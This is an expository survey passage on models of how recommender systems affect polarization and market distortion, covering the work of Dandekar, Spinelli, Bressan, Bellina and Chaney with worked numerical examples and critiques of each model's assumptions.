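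They call a recommender polarizing for a reader who owns mostly red books if the next book the reader accepts is red with probability greater than x. For a reader who owns mostly blue books, the same condition applies with the colors swapped. Unlike the test for friends, this test applies to a single reader and does not measure disagreement with anyone else.

### A reader with 80% red books

Suppose that the readers' red shares average 0.5 and have a variance V of 0.05, so that they typically lie about 0.22 from the average. People with many red books are more likely to own any particular red book. The average red share among its owners is therefore above 0.5, and it works out as

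(¼ + V) / ½ = ½ + 2V = 0.60

By symmetry, the owners of a blue book have an average red share of 0.40. A walk therefore ends at a red book 60% of the time if it passes through a red book and 40% of the time if it passes through a blue one.

For a reader with 80% red books, SimpleSALSA recommends red with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. An unbiased reader who accepts these books becomes more moderate. A biased reader accepts red recommendations with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.2, so the red share among accepted books is

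(0.56 × 0.8) / (0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84

SimpleICF starts from a red book 80% of the time. Each red book is then a more likely end point than each blue one, so over a very large number of walks it always recommends a red book. If it starts from a blue book, it always recommends a blue one. It therefore recommends red 80% of the time, which leaves an unbiased reader's share unchanged on average. In SimplePPR, a walk has a 0.56 chance of ending at a red book and a 0.44 chance of ending at a blue one. There are equally many red and blue books, so each red book is a slightly more likely end point than each blue one, and SimplePPR always recommends a red book.

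| Recommender | Red among recommendations | Red among books a biased reader accepts | Recommendations a biased reader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 56% | 84% | 54% |
| SimpleICF | 80% | 94% | 68% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The general proof works the same way. For any reader with x above 0.5, SimpleSALSA recommends red with probability ½ + 4V(x − ½), which lies between ½ and x because the variance of a share cannot exceed ¼. SimpleICF recommends red with probability x. Neither polarizes an unbiased reader. A biased reader's choices multiply the odds of red by x/(1 − x). Both recommenders suggest red more than half the time, so the odds among accepted books are higher than the reader's present odds, and both polarize biased readers. SimplePPR recommends only red to anyone above 0.5, so it polarizes both biased and unbiased readers.

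Dandekar and colleagues show that if acceptance depends on xᵇ and (1 − x)ᵇ, SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarize for every b of at least 1. By the same arithmetic, SimpleICF polarizes the 80% reader at any b above 0, and SimpleSALSA does so once b exceeds about 0.83.

The last column of the table shows why a seller might prefer the most polarizing recommender. Dandekar and colleagues leave open whether more relevant recommendations are always more polarizing. In this example, the more relevant recommendations are also more polarizing, much as extra clicks came with distortion for Rossi's reader.

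### What other readers contribute

Other readers are the software's only source of information about colour. If every reader had an even mix, the owners of red books would have no more of them than anyone else, and the walks would favour neither colour. If readers were more divided, with V = 0.15, SimpleSALSA would recommend red 68% of the time instead of 56% to a reader whose books are 80% red, even though that reader's own collection had not changed.

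SimpleSALSA's moderating effect also depends on the assumption that the average reader owns equal numbers of red and blue books, because the algorithm mixes a reader's own taste with the population's. If the average share were 70% red, with the variance still at 0.05, an unbiased reader with 60% red books would get red recommendations about 68% of the time and become redder.

### Limits of the single step

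The theorems on recommenders show the direction of the effect but little about its size. If the 80% reader owns 20 books, accepting one more red book raises the red share to only 81%. Dandekar and colleagues hold everyone else's collection fixed and leave changing collections to future work. In a real shop, other customers would get recommendations too. If these made collections more one-sided, V would rise and SimpleSALSA's later recommendations would also become more one-sided.

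Treating the share of red books in a person's collection as their opinion is a strong assumption. Among people with no blue books, someone with one red book has the same opinion as someone with a hundred. Every purchase counts as a move towards the book's side, and a rejected recommendation has no effect, whereas in Rossi's model even an ignored headline changes the reader's opinion. The theorems are therefore about what people collect, and they apply to beliefs only if owning a more one-sided collection makes a person's beliefs more one-sided.

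Friends could hold an 80% reader back or push the reader further, as they could with Rossi's reader. Dandekar and colleagues could have studied this with their own model of friends, but they never combined it with the recommenders.

### Running the loop for a thousand steps

In *Closed-Loop Opinion Formation*, Spinelli and Crovella (2017) examined what happens when users and recommenders keep reacting to each other, and concluded that earlier studies were too simplistic. In the doctoral dissertation *Empirical studies of factors affecting opinion dynamics*, Spinelli (2019) describes simulations of the three recommenders with 4,700 readers and 3,700 items, half of them red. Readers began with about 40 items each. At each of 1,000 steps, every reader got one recommendation, and then all collections changed at the same time. Unbiased readers accepted every recommendation, and biased readers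 followed the rule in the theorems.

Spinelli measured how mixed each collection was by its entropy, which is 1 for equal numbers of red and blue items, 0.72 for an 80/20 split and 0 for a single colour.

Almost nothing changed in the first simulations. The recommenders could suggest items that the reader already owned, as the theorems also allow, and in a finite catalogue SimpleICF and SimplePPR tended to recommend the same item repeatedly. Spinelli therefore blocked repeats and ran the simulations once with readers who started with an even mix on average and once with readers who started with an average of 60% red.

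| Starting mix | Recommender | Unbiased readers' collections | Biased readers' collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | SimpleSALSA | More mixed | Less mixed |
| Even | SimpleICF | More mixed | More mixed, then less mixed |
| Even | SimplePPR | More mixed | More mixed |
| 60% red | SimpleSALSA | More mixed | Much less mixed |
| 60% red | SimpleICF | Much less mixed | Much less mixed |
| 60% red | SimplePPR | Much less mixed | Much less mixed |

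With an even start, SimplePPR made collections more mixed, although according to the theorem it polarizes everyone. Spinelli explains that SimplePPR favours the best-connected items, which included both colours with an even start. It kept offering the same popular item until the reader accepted it, so even biased readers acquired popular items of both colours. The changes were small in all the even-start simulations. The largest downward trend was about 0.03 over the 1,000 steps, roughly the difference between an even collection and a 60/40 one.

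These results challenge the theorems less than they appear to. Dandekar and colleagues assume that readers differ in their underlying taste for red books, with as many leaning one way as the other. In Spinelli's even-start simulations, all readers had the same expected mix and differed only by chance, so there was almost no pattern of taste for the walks to detect. The 60% start broke the assumption of balance, because the whole population leaned red. The best-connected items were then red, and SimpleICF and SimplePPR recommended red to nearly everyone. Collections became much less mixed across the whole population, so readers grew both more one-sided and more alike. Neither start contained two opposed camps, which is where the theorems would predict a growing split.

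In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the top item was much more sensitive to a small initial imbalance than one that picked at random from good candidates. When readers were unbiased and 60% of their books were initially of one kind, SimpleSALSA made collections more mixed, while the other two recommenders made them much more one-sided.

Spinelli also simulated a recommender that predicts star ratings, starting from real ratings of films and books. One user at a time received 400 recommendations while everyone else's ratings stayed fixed. The user gave each recommended item the highest rating with a set probability, and otherwise the lowest. Spinelli compared the usual method, which recommends the item with the highest predicted rating, with random recommendations. Users' preferences became more varied under both methods, but less so under the usual one. When users mostly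 liked what they got, the usual method made their preferences differ more from other people's than random recommendations did, but strengthened those preferences less.

In this part, a user's preferences are the full list of ratings that the software predicts for them. Some of the measured change may therefore come from the software revising its estimates rather than from a change in the user's tastes.

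## Recommending what friends bought: Bressan and colleagues' model

The random walks in Dandekar's recommenders connect readers who own the same books, even if they have never met. Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016), in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, instead start from a fixed network of links between users, which can represent friendships, follows or measured similarity. They ask how much recommending purchases along these links changes what a whole market buys.

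### How a purchase happens

Every user has a fixed personal taste, which gives the probability of choosing each product without a recommendation. A buyer follows this taste with probability 1 − q. Otherwise, the software picks one of the users the buyer is linked to, then one of that user's past purchases, and the buyer buys the same thing. Products that user has bought often are more likely to be picked. The purchase is added to the buyer's record, so other people may copy it later.

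Links can run one way, as when a reader follows a columnist who doesn't follow back. Users may differ in how often they buy, their value of q and the weight they give each link. If everyone has an equal link to everyone else, the model becomes a bestseller recommender, which suggests products in proportion to their total sales.

The model covers only products that people can buy repeatedly, such as food or nights at a particular club. Bressan and colleagues leave books and films to future work.

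### Two readers and two newspapers

Suppose Eva and Finn each buy one newspaper a day, and each is the other's only link. Eva's taste is always for the pro-toll paper and Finn's is always for the anti-toll paper. On the pro-toll paper, their tastes are therefore 1 and 0. With q = 0.2, the pro-toll paper's long-run shares of their purchases satisfy

Eva's share = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × Finn's share

Finn's share = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × Eva's share

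Substituting the second line into the first gives Eva's share as 0.8 ÷ 0.96 = 0.83, so Finn's is 0.17. Each now buys the other side's paper about one day in six. Together they still buy the two papers equally often, so a publisher looking only at total sales would see no effect of the recommender.

The same reasoning works for any network. If uᵢ is person i's taste for a product and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j, the long-run shares satisfy

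xᵢ = (1 − q)·uᵢ + q·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

This is the resting point of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with taste replacing prejudice and 1 − q replacing λ. For the whole population, the solution is x = (I − qW)⁻¹(1 − q)u, where W is the table of link weights and I is the identity matrix. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* gives the same expression for opinions. Bressan's buyers, however, copy one purchase at a time, so the averaging appears only over many purchases.

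### When the market settles

Bressan and colleagues prove that expected shares converge to this solution if the expected weight of any single old purchase in a user's recommendations goes to zero. This condition holds whether the software picks at random from a user's whole record or picks only from the last ten purchases.

The proof tracks how far people's records are from the solution. Suppose every record is within some distance c of it. Buyers who follow their own taste add no error, while those who copy, which happens with probability q, pass on an error of at most c. New purchases are therefore off by at most q × c on average. As old purchases count for less, the records also move closer to the solution, and the argument repeats with a smaller c.

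The result can fail if old purchases don't lose their influence over time. Suppose everyone first bought the same paper and the software always recommends first purchases. That paper would keep at least 20% of sales forever, even if nobody liked it. If old purchases do lose their influence, people's starting records don't affect the long-run shares. Rossi's reader, by contrast, could end up on either side of an issue because of two early clicks.

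Convergence can be slow. When the software picks at random from the whole record, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to t^(q − 1), where t is the number of purchases. Ten times as many purchases reduce the bound to about a sixth of its size when q = 0.2, but only to about four-fifths when q = 0.9. The simulations ran for an average of 10,000 purchases per user, which would take about 27 years for someone who buys a newspaper every day.

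### Whose taste counts

The formula also shows where purchases come from. With q = 0.2, 80% of a user's purchases reflect the user's own taste directly. Another 16% reflect the taste of someone one link away, 3.2% the taste of someone two links away, and the remaining 0.8% come from further off. (Some of these chains lead back to the buyer, which is why Eva's share is 0.83 and not 0.80.)

Bressan and colleagues define a user's influence as the fraction of all purchases in the market that trace back to that user's taste. The calculation generalizes PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages. In *Two Steps to Obfuscation*, Friedkin and Johnsen (2014) point out that their 1990 and 1991 models already contained the same formula.

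Users can have high influence because they have many followers or because their followers follow few other accounts. The 88th most influential user in a Google+ network ranked only 11,155th by number of followers, with 243. Of those followers, 34 followed nobody else, so every recommendation they took came from this user. At q = 0.2, these 34 alone give the user as much influence as about five average users. People also gain influence if they are among the few accounts that an influential user follows.

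### Experiments on six networks

Bressan and colleagues used networks from Google+, Slashdot, Yelp and Facebook, and two from Twitter, with between about 64,000 and 42 million users. They set q at 0.2, higher than they thought the evidence supported, to give the recommender a good chance of distorting the market. They measured distortion as a product's long-run market share divided by its share without the recommender, so 1 means no change.

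With tastes drawn at random from four different distributions, the distortion always lay between 0.998 and 1.002. Some users had more influence than 80 average users, but none of them accounted for a significant part of any market. In the larger Twitter network, 0.6% of users held 10% of the influence, compared with at least 4% of users in each of the other five networks.

In a second experiment, the software recommended products in proportion to the square of their share of a friend's purchases, so popular products were recommended more than proportionally. If 60% of a friend's purchases are of one paper and 40% of another, it recommends the first 69% of the time. One product also started with an advantage, as users' average taste for it was up to five times that for any other. With ten products, the leader's share could rise considerably, but always by less than in a network where everyone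 was linked to everyone.

The third experiment added a "media tycoon", a node that every user follows and that always recommends the same product. Its influence was between 3.4% and 13.4%, depending on the network, and the product's share rose to between 105% and 150% of its undistorted level. At q = 0.2 the tycoon's influence could never exceed 20%, because a purchase traces back to it only if the buyer took a recommendation. Following many other accounts dilutes the tycoon's influence further. The distortion is larger for products that were less popular to begin with. If the tycoon has 10% influence and its product is otherwise typical, a product with half the market rises to 55%, which is 110% of its undistorted share, while one with a tenth of the market rises to 19%, which is 190%.

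### Do social networks prevent distortion?

Bressan and colleagues conclude that real social networks are "a bulwark against market distortion", but in the proportional version of their model the network contributes little to this protection. If everyone has equal links to everyone, all users have the same influence and the distortion is exactly 1, whatever their tastes. A real network can therefore only match that result or do worse.

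Real networks did well in the experiments because of how the tastes were chosen. When everyone buys equally often, the change in a product's share equals the covariance between users' tastes for it and their influence, measured as a multiple of the average user's influence. Suppose nine people follow a tenth, who follows nobody. The tenth person has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of the total influence. If only this person likes a product, the recommender raises its share from 10% to 28%. If only one of the nine likes it, its share falls from 10% to 8%.

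Bressan and colleagues describe no connection between a user's taste and position in the network. If there is none, the covariance differs from zero only by chance, and in a large population the difference is tiny. With 100,000 users, tastes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and influence that typically differs from the average by as much as the average itself, chance would change a product's share by about 0.2%, similar to the reported result.

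On real platforms, popular users often differ from everyone else. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, found that 3.1% of people in a Twitter sample had used #ferguson, a hashtag associated with a social movement, but that on average 12.1% of the accounts a person followed had used it. If using the hashtag were a fixed taste in Bressan's model, copying at q = 0.2 would raise its share to at least 0.8 × 3.1% + 0.16 × 12.1% = 4.4%, more than 1.4 times its true share.

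This was the most extreme of the 1,153 hashtags studied, and many showed almost no bias. Some of the 3.1% may also have copied the hashtag from others, so their use of it may not purely reflect their own tastes. Still, the example shows that a real network can distort a share by much more than 0.2% when popular accounts favour one side.

Tastes also cluster among friends. Sharma, Gemici and Cosley (2013), in *Friends, Strangers, and the Value of Ego Networks for Recommendation*, measured the overlap between two people's likes as the number of items both liked divided by the number either liked. For musical artists on Facebook, the average overlap was 4.0% between friends and 2.3% between strangers. For Twitter hashtags, it was 4.3% between friends and 0.2% between strangers. Because friends already buy similar things, copying changes each person's purchases less. But clustering also makes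 chance differences larger, since a whole group of like-minded people may happen to be influential.

More than proportional copying is a separate problem. Suppose there are ten products and everyone has the same taste, so that each person is five times as likely to choose the leader as any other product. Under the squared rule with q = 0.2, the leader's share would rise from 36% to about 46% on any network, because every friend recommends the same things. A network can limit a bestseller's growth only where people's tastes differ.

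### Do people follow their friends?

The model assumes that someone who takes a recommendation simply buys what a friend bought. Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, tested something close to this with 237 people, mostly students, at one university. Participants picked musical artists they didn't know but their Facebook friends had liked. They saw each artist's name and picture with one of five short explanations, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the artist out. At least three days later, 175 of them rated some of the artists after listening to a few songs, without seeing the explanations again.

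| Explanation | Average likelihood of checking out | Average rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| A random friend's name | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends who like the artist | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of likes on all of Facebook | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| A close friend's name | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| A close friend's name and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Showing a close friend's name with a count was significantly more persuasive than showing a random friend's name or a count alone, but the differences were small compared with the variation between ratings. A random friend's name was no more persuasive than the number of likes from strangers. In Bressan and colleagues' experiments, each of a user's links had an equal chance of being picked, although their general model could give close friends more weight.

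Sharma and Cosley's study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show how much a friend's name adds. They fitted a curve to the ratings that mixed people's own expectations with the effect of the explanation, and people's own expectations had a weight between 0.61 and 0.74. This weight describes the spread of ratings rather than how often people copied, so it isn't equivalent to 1 − q. It also varied widely between groups of users. One participant automatically ruled out artists liked by friends with different tastes, whereas in Bressan's model a friend's purchase of a product can never make a user less likely to buy it.

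Evidence on actual behaviour suggests copying is much rarer than q = 0.2. Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds*, studied four sites for music, books, films and photos. They counted how often users acted on items that had just appeared in their friends' feeds, then subtracted the overlap with strangers whose past tastes matched the user's as closely as the friends' did. Only 0.2% to 0.7% of actions remained as likely copying. With q = 0.005, Eva's and Finn's shares would be 0.995 and 0.005 instead of 0.83 and 0.17. The method misses slower influence, conversations outside the site and recommendations by software, so it underestimates total influence.

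A friend's endorsement can have a larger effect when people see it next to a single item. Huang, Aral and colleagues ran a field experiment on the Chinese social network WeChat, reported in *Social Advertising Effectiveness Across Products* (2020). They found that showing one friend's like made users 33.75% more likely to click on an advertisement. This is a relative increase from a low rate, since few people click on advertisements. The effect was stronger for food, clothing and cars than for financial services.

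*Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that the first like on an advertisement raised clicks, while further likes mainly led people to add their own. According to HKUST (2025), Lin's university in Hong Kong, the experiment covered more than 5.5 million advertisement views, and the first like added nearly one percentage point to likes and clicks. If purchases follow the same pattern, a product with one endorsement would gain almost as much as one with twenty. Copying would then rise less than proportionally with popularity, and bestsellers would grow less than in either version of Bressan's model.

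Friends can also bring in unfamiliar material. In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) randomly gave 2.1 million WeChat users either articles chosen by software or articles shared by friends, with or without the friends' names. Friends' articles were slightly more likely to be on topics the user hadn't clicked on in the previous month. But users who got the software's choices clicked on a slightly larger share of new topics, even compared with those who saw their friends' names. The topics were broad categories such as education and religion, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone read opposing views.

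### From purchases to beliefs

Bressan's model does not include changes in belief. Tastes stay fixed, so if the software stopped recommending, everyone would immediately go back to buying according to their own taste. Finn buys the pro-toll paper one day in six, but in the model the paper cannot persuade him. Reading the shares as opinions, as the match with the Friedkin–Johnsen model suggests, adds the assumption that people come to believe what they copy. Models from 2026 in which friends and a feed both change opinions make that assumption explicitly.

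Sharma and Cosley's music study gives some reason to distinguish the two. The explanations affected which artists people thought they would try, but had no significant effect on how much they liked the music days later, and the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.17. Politics may differ, because a listener can judge a song by hearing it, but a newspaper reader usually can't check an article's claims about a road toll.

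## Recommending what similar users clicked: Bellina and colleagues' model

Users in Bressan's model copy purchases along links that never change. In *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023) replace those links with similarity scores, which the software recalculates after every click. Two strangers can start to influence each other because their clicks match, and stop when their clicks diverge. The model generalizes the user-based filtering that matched Ana with Ben. Its users have no friends and no tastes of their own, so any agreement or division must come from the recommendations and chance.

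### How a click happens

N users click again and again on M items, which may be songs, articles or opinions. (Bellina and colleagues use "item" and "opinion" interchangeably.) The software counts how often each user has clicked on each item. Every count starts at 1/(M − 1), so that each item has some chance at the beginning. At each step the simulation picks a user u at random, who clicks on item i with probability

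P(u, i) = Σᵥ W(u, v) × C(v, i)

The sum runs over all users v, including u. W(u, v) is the weight that v's record gets in u's recommendations, and C(v, i) depends on how much of v's record consists of item i:

W(u, v) = s(u, v)^α ÷ Σₖ s(u, k)^α

C(v, i) = r(v, i)^β ÷ Σⱼ r(v, j)^β

Here r(v, i) is v's click count for item i, and s(u, v) is the cosine similarity of u's and v's click records. This is the sum, over all items, of the product of the two users' counts, divided by the product of the square roots of each user's sum of squared counts. The similarity is 1 if both users divide their clicks among items in the same proportions and 0 if they have clicked no item in common.

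Suppose there are only two users and two articles. Ana has clicked nine times on the pro-toll article and once on the anti-toll one, and Dev has clicked twice and eight times. Leaving out the small starting counts, their similarity is (9 × 2 + 1 × 8) ÷ (√82 × √68) = 0.35. With β = 1, the formula gives:

| α | Weight of Ana's own record | Ana's chance of a pro-toll click | Dev's chance of a pro-toll click |
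|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

At α = 0, everyone's click history counts equally, so all users get the same recommendations. As α rises, each user's recommendations depend more on their own past clicks and those of very similar users.

A larger exponent β gives more weight to the most-clicked articles in each record. Ana's nine-to-one record gives the pro-toll article a share of 0.75 at β = 0.5, 0.90 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 2. Standard user-based filtering corresponds to α = β = 1.

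The formula combines the software's choice with the user's, so a β above 1 could describe a ranking that favours top items, people who prefer what is familiar, or both.

### Narrowing to one item

The threshold for β is easiest to see with a single user and two articles. Suppose 60% of Ana's clicks so far are on the pro-toll article, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The formula raises these odds to the power β. The probability that her next click is on the pro-toll article is 0.55 if β = 0.5, 0.60 if β = 1 and 0.69 if β = 2, and over many clicks her record moves towards that probability. She returns to an even split if β is below 1, but if β is above 1 she moves further from an even split until she clicks on only one article.

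The argument also works with M items. If an item's share is 1/M + ε, with ε small, the chance of clicking on it next is about 1/M + βε. The share changes in proportion to (β − 1)ε, so an even mix is stable below β = 1 and unstable above it. Other users don't shift this threshold, because when everyone is close to an even mix, their records are nearly identical and the similarity weights hardly differ. The population's average lean then grows or shrinks by the same rule.

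Near the threshold the change is extremely slow, because each new click is a smaller share of the growing record. A small lean grows in proportion to t^(β − 1), where t is the number of clicks per user. At β = 1.1, the number of clicks must grow about a thousandfold for the lean to double. Bellina and colleagues leave the time needed to reach the long-run state to future work.

### Agreeing or splitting

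If β is above 1, each person's clicks narrow to one item, and α affects whether it is the same item for everyone. Suppose there are two equally large camps with different favourites, and each person has made 1% of their clicks on the other camp's item. The similarity between members of opposite camps is then about 0.02. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that β is so large that only each person's favourite counts.

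| α | Chance of clicking on the other camp's item | Present share of such clicks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4% | 1% | The camps move together |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1% | The camps move together |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1% | The camps move further apart |

As the camps separate, their similarity falls roughly in proportion to the remaining stray clicks. If α is above 1, the influence between the camps falls faster than the stray clicks do, so a split can last. If α is below 1, it falls more slowly, and the smaller camp eventually joins the larger one. Bellina and colleagues extend this result to every β above 1.

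The model therefore has three kinds of long-run behaviour, which Bellina and colleagues call phases:

| | α below 1 | α above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Disorder: everyone clicks on all items equally often | Disorder |
| β above 1 | Consensus: everyone clicks on the same item | Polarization: groups form, each with its own item |

Bellina and colleagues call a population polarized if at least two groups have settled on different items. In simulations, they detect polarization from the variance between users' click shares, which is zero under both disorder and consensus.

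A small group needs a larger α to hold together. By the same arithmetic, a group with 10% of the population holds together at α = 1.5 only if stray clicks are below about 0.15%, while at α = 3 the limit is about 11%.

With two users and two items, each state of the model is a point in a square whose axes show each user's share of clicks on the first item. The centre represents disorder, the two corners where both users choose the same item represent consensus, and the other two corners represent polarization. When the exponents α and β are both 0.5, every path leads to the centre. With β = 1.5 and α = 0.5, every path leads to a consensus corner. Raising α to 1.5 creates a small area around each polarized corner where paths lead to that corner instead. These areas grow with α until each of the four corners attracts paths from a quarter of the square.

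Consensus is therefore still possible when α is above 1, but it becomes very unlikely in a large system. At very large α each user settles on an item at random. Whichever item one user settles on, each of the other N − 1 users matches it with probability 1/M, so the chance that all of them agree is

(1/M)^(N − 1) = M^(1 − N)

The predicted chance of consensus is 1/2 for two users and two items, and one in 10,000 for five users and ten items. In simulations at α = 2, the chance of consensus fell with the number of items at the predicted rate once there were enough items, although it stayed higher than the formula's value. In simulations at α = 10, it also fell with the number of users as predicted, again provided there were enough items.

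With few items, polarization occurs only when α is noticeably above 1, and adding users doesn't remove the difference. The starting counts help explain why. If two people's first clicks are on different items, their similarity is 0.8 when there are two items but only 0.03 when there are 100. With the same software, a population choosing between two sides of an issue is therefore more likely to end in agreement than one choosing among thousands of songs.

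### One user alone and a thousand together

A user's similarity to their own record is always 1. As α becomes very large, the weight of everyone less similar falls to zero, and the data of anyone with exactly the same proportions of clicks would lead to the same recommendations anyway. Each user's recommendations then effectively depend only on their own clicks, as they did for Rossi's reader. The model therefore allows a comparison between isolated users and users who share all their data, with everything else unchanged.

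For 1,000 users and two sides of an issue, the formulas give these long-run results:

| β | Isolated users (α very large) | Shared data (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Everyone has an even mix | Everyone has an even mix |
| Exactly 1 | Each user is equally likely to end at any mix | Everyone has nearly the same mix, usually within a few points of even |
| Above 1 | About half click only on one side, half only on the other | Everyone clicks on the same side |

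The results at β = 1 come from the Pólya urn, a probability problem in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of each colour settles at a value that depends on the early draws. An isolated user's click record behaves the same way. Shared data is like one large urn that starts with many balls, so a few early draws make little difference.

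Using other people's data thus makes users more moderate at β = 1. When β is above 1, each user becomes as one-sided as they would have alone, but they all end up on the same side.

Bellina and colleagues regard the boundary at β = 1 as ideal, because recommendations there can be personal without trapping users in a filter bubble. That seems generous, since their formula for isolated users implies that, with 100 items, about 70% of users end up giving more than half their clicks to a single item.

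Recommendations may not stay personal at β = 1 either. The click probability is then a weighted average of users' click shares, as in the DeGroot model, with weights that depend on similarity. Ana's and Dev's shares of pro-toll clicks are 0.90 and 0.20. At α = 1, the probabilities that their next clicks are pro-toll are 0.72 and 0.38, so their records become more alike. At α = 5, their records barely change.

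### Adding people's own tastes

Users in the model don't prefer one item to another, which matters especially for opinions. Suppose that, as in Bressan's model, users follow the recommender with probability q and otherwise choose either side with equal probability. A small lean ε then changes the next click probability by q × β × ε, so an even mix becomes unstable only when β is above 1/q. For q = 0.2, the threshold for β rises from 1 to 5.

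Users with their own tastes could also never become completely one-sided. If Ana's own taste were 70% pro-toll and q were 0.2, her long-run share of pro-toll clicks would lie between 0.56 and 0.76, whatever the values of α and β. The software could still push her towards either end of that range, and similar users' clicks would partly determine which.

The model also doesn't assign positions to items, so two groups that settle on different pro-toll articles count as polarized, just as a pro-toll group and an anti-toll group would. The results apply to opinions only if each item represents a separate view and people believe whatever they click on most.

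### The comparison with last.fm

Bellina and colleagues compared their model with listening records from last.fm, a music site that logs what its members play and recommends music to them. They drew random samples of users from a dataset of more than 27 billion plays, kept the most popular artists, and treated each play as a click on the artist. They then simulated the same number of users and artists for as many steps as the average user had plays.

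Bellina and colleagues set β to 1 because users spread their plays very unevenly over artists without concentrating entirely on one, as the model predicts at that boundary. They then looked for the α that best matched three distributions: how often users played each artist, how similar users were to one another, and how popular the artists were. The table gives the quality of each match as an adjusted R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

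| Users | Artists | Best α | Plays | Similarity | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.74 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

The model fits popularity worst, though still better than a plain urn model, which scored between 0.29 and 0.50. Bellina and colleagues call the agreement partial and note that their model leaves out the site's social network, people's own preferences, and patterns over time, such as periods when someone listens more than usual. Real users also differ widely in how much they listen, whereas simulated users all click about equally often.

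Bellina and colleagues interpret an α near 2 as a sign that last.fm users influence one another through collaborative filtering. The data are consistent with this but can't establish it. People who like the same kind of music would have similar listening histories even without collaborative filtering, and last.fm also logs what its members play in other music players.

The fitted value of α also depends on the starting counts, which Bellina and colleagues made much smaller for this comparison than in the basic model. With 1,000 users and 500 artists, a simulated listener's first play makes up 99.9% of their record, so without other users they would play that artist practically forever. Almost all the variety in the simulation therefore has to come from other users. Real listeners also discover music on the radio, at concerts and through friends, so some of the influence that α attributes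 to other users may come from these sources.

### Friends or similar strangers

An older simulation compared shared interests with social ties directly. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences and had each of them choose one item per step. Users knew nearly all of an item's value to them in advance, but its place in the list also affected their choice. They chose the tenth item over the first only if it was worth about six times as much to them.

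Chaney and colleagues tested six recommenders. One recommended items at random, and an "ideal" one ranked them by the user's true preferences. The other four used overall popularity, item features, friends' past choices, or matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering that learns a short list of numbers for each user and item. The researchers measured how similar two users had become by how much their chosen items overlapped, and compared this with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

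When the recommenders learned from users' choices only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, and the effect soon faded. When the recommenders relearned at every step, the extra overlap kept growing under all of them except the random one, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. Users who got the least value tended to be the most homogenized. Among pairs of users drawn at random, the popularity recommender increased overlap most, followed by matrix factorization and the friend-based recommender, which had similar effects, and then the recommender based on item features.

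This suggests that it makes little difference whether software learns from friends or from strangers with similar behaviour, but the design of the simulation made that result likely. Chaney and colleagues generated the friendships from the users' preferences, so friends had similar tastes. They left out neighbour-based filtering, the kind in Bellina's model, because in such a simulation it would hardly differ from the friend-based recommender. Both methods add up the choices of a group of people, but users pick the group in the friend-based method and the software picks it in the neighbour-based one. On real sites friends can have different tastes, and the two methods could then give different results.

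The finding that recommenders make users more alike than they should be also depends on how users are paired for comparison. Chaney and colleagues paired users whom the recommender rated as most similar, and these pairs could change whenever it was retrained. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and at first paired each user with the person whose true preferences were closest, a difference of one line of code. With these pairs, matrix factorization and the recommender based on item features made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

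The reversal makes sense. The ideal recommender sends two people with the same taste to the same items, so their choices overlap a lot. Software that misjudges one of them sends the two to different items, which lowers the overlap without helping either. Pairing people whom the software already treats alike tends to produce a high overlap almost by construction. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a tool for such simulations, also repeated Chaney's experiment, with 400 runs per recommender instead of the original ten. More runs reduce random noise, but they don't help determine which pairs to compare.

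### Does feedback make users alike?

Some simulations suggest that recommenders narrow what each person consumes, and others suggest that they make people more alike. According to Winecoff and colleagues, researchers disagree partly because they call both outcomes "homogenization". The two occur together in the consensus phase of Bellina and colleagues' model, but may not in other models.

Anwar and colleagues simulated a recommender close to Bellina's. It scored each item by how many people had consumed it, giving more weight to similar people, roughly as Bellina's model does when α = 1. Like their other recommenders based on past consumption, it hardly changed the range of items that people consumed on average. But people with unusual tastes consumed a wider range than they did without recommendations, while those with typical tastes consumed a narrower one.

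A different recommender, which compared each item's popularity only with that of other items in the same genre, widened the range for both groups. The top items in small genres so scored as highly as those in large ones. Users' averages still moved closer together. A news site could do the equivalent by promoting the most-read articles on each side of an issue instead of the most-read articles overall.

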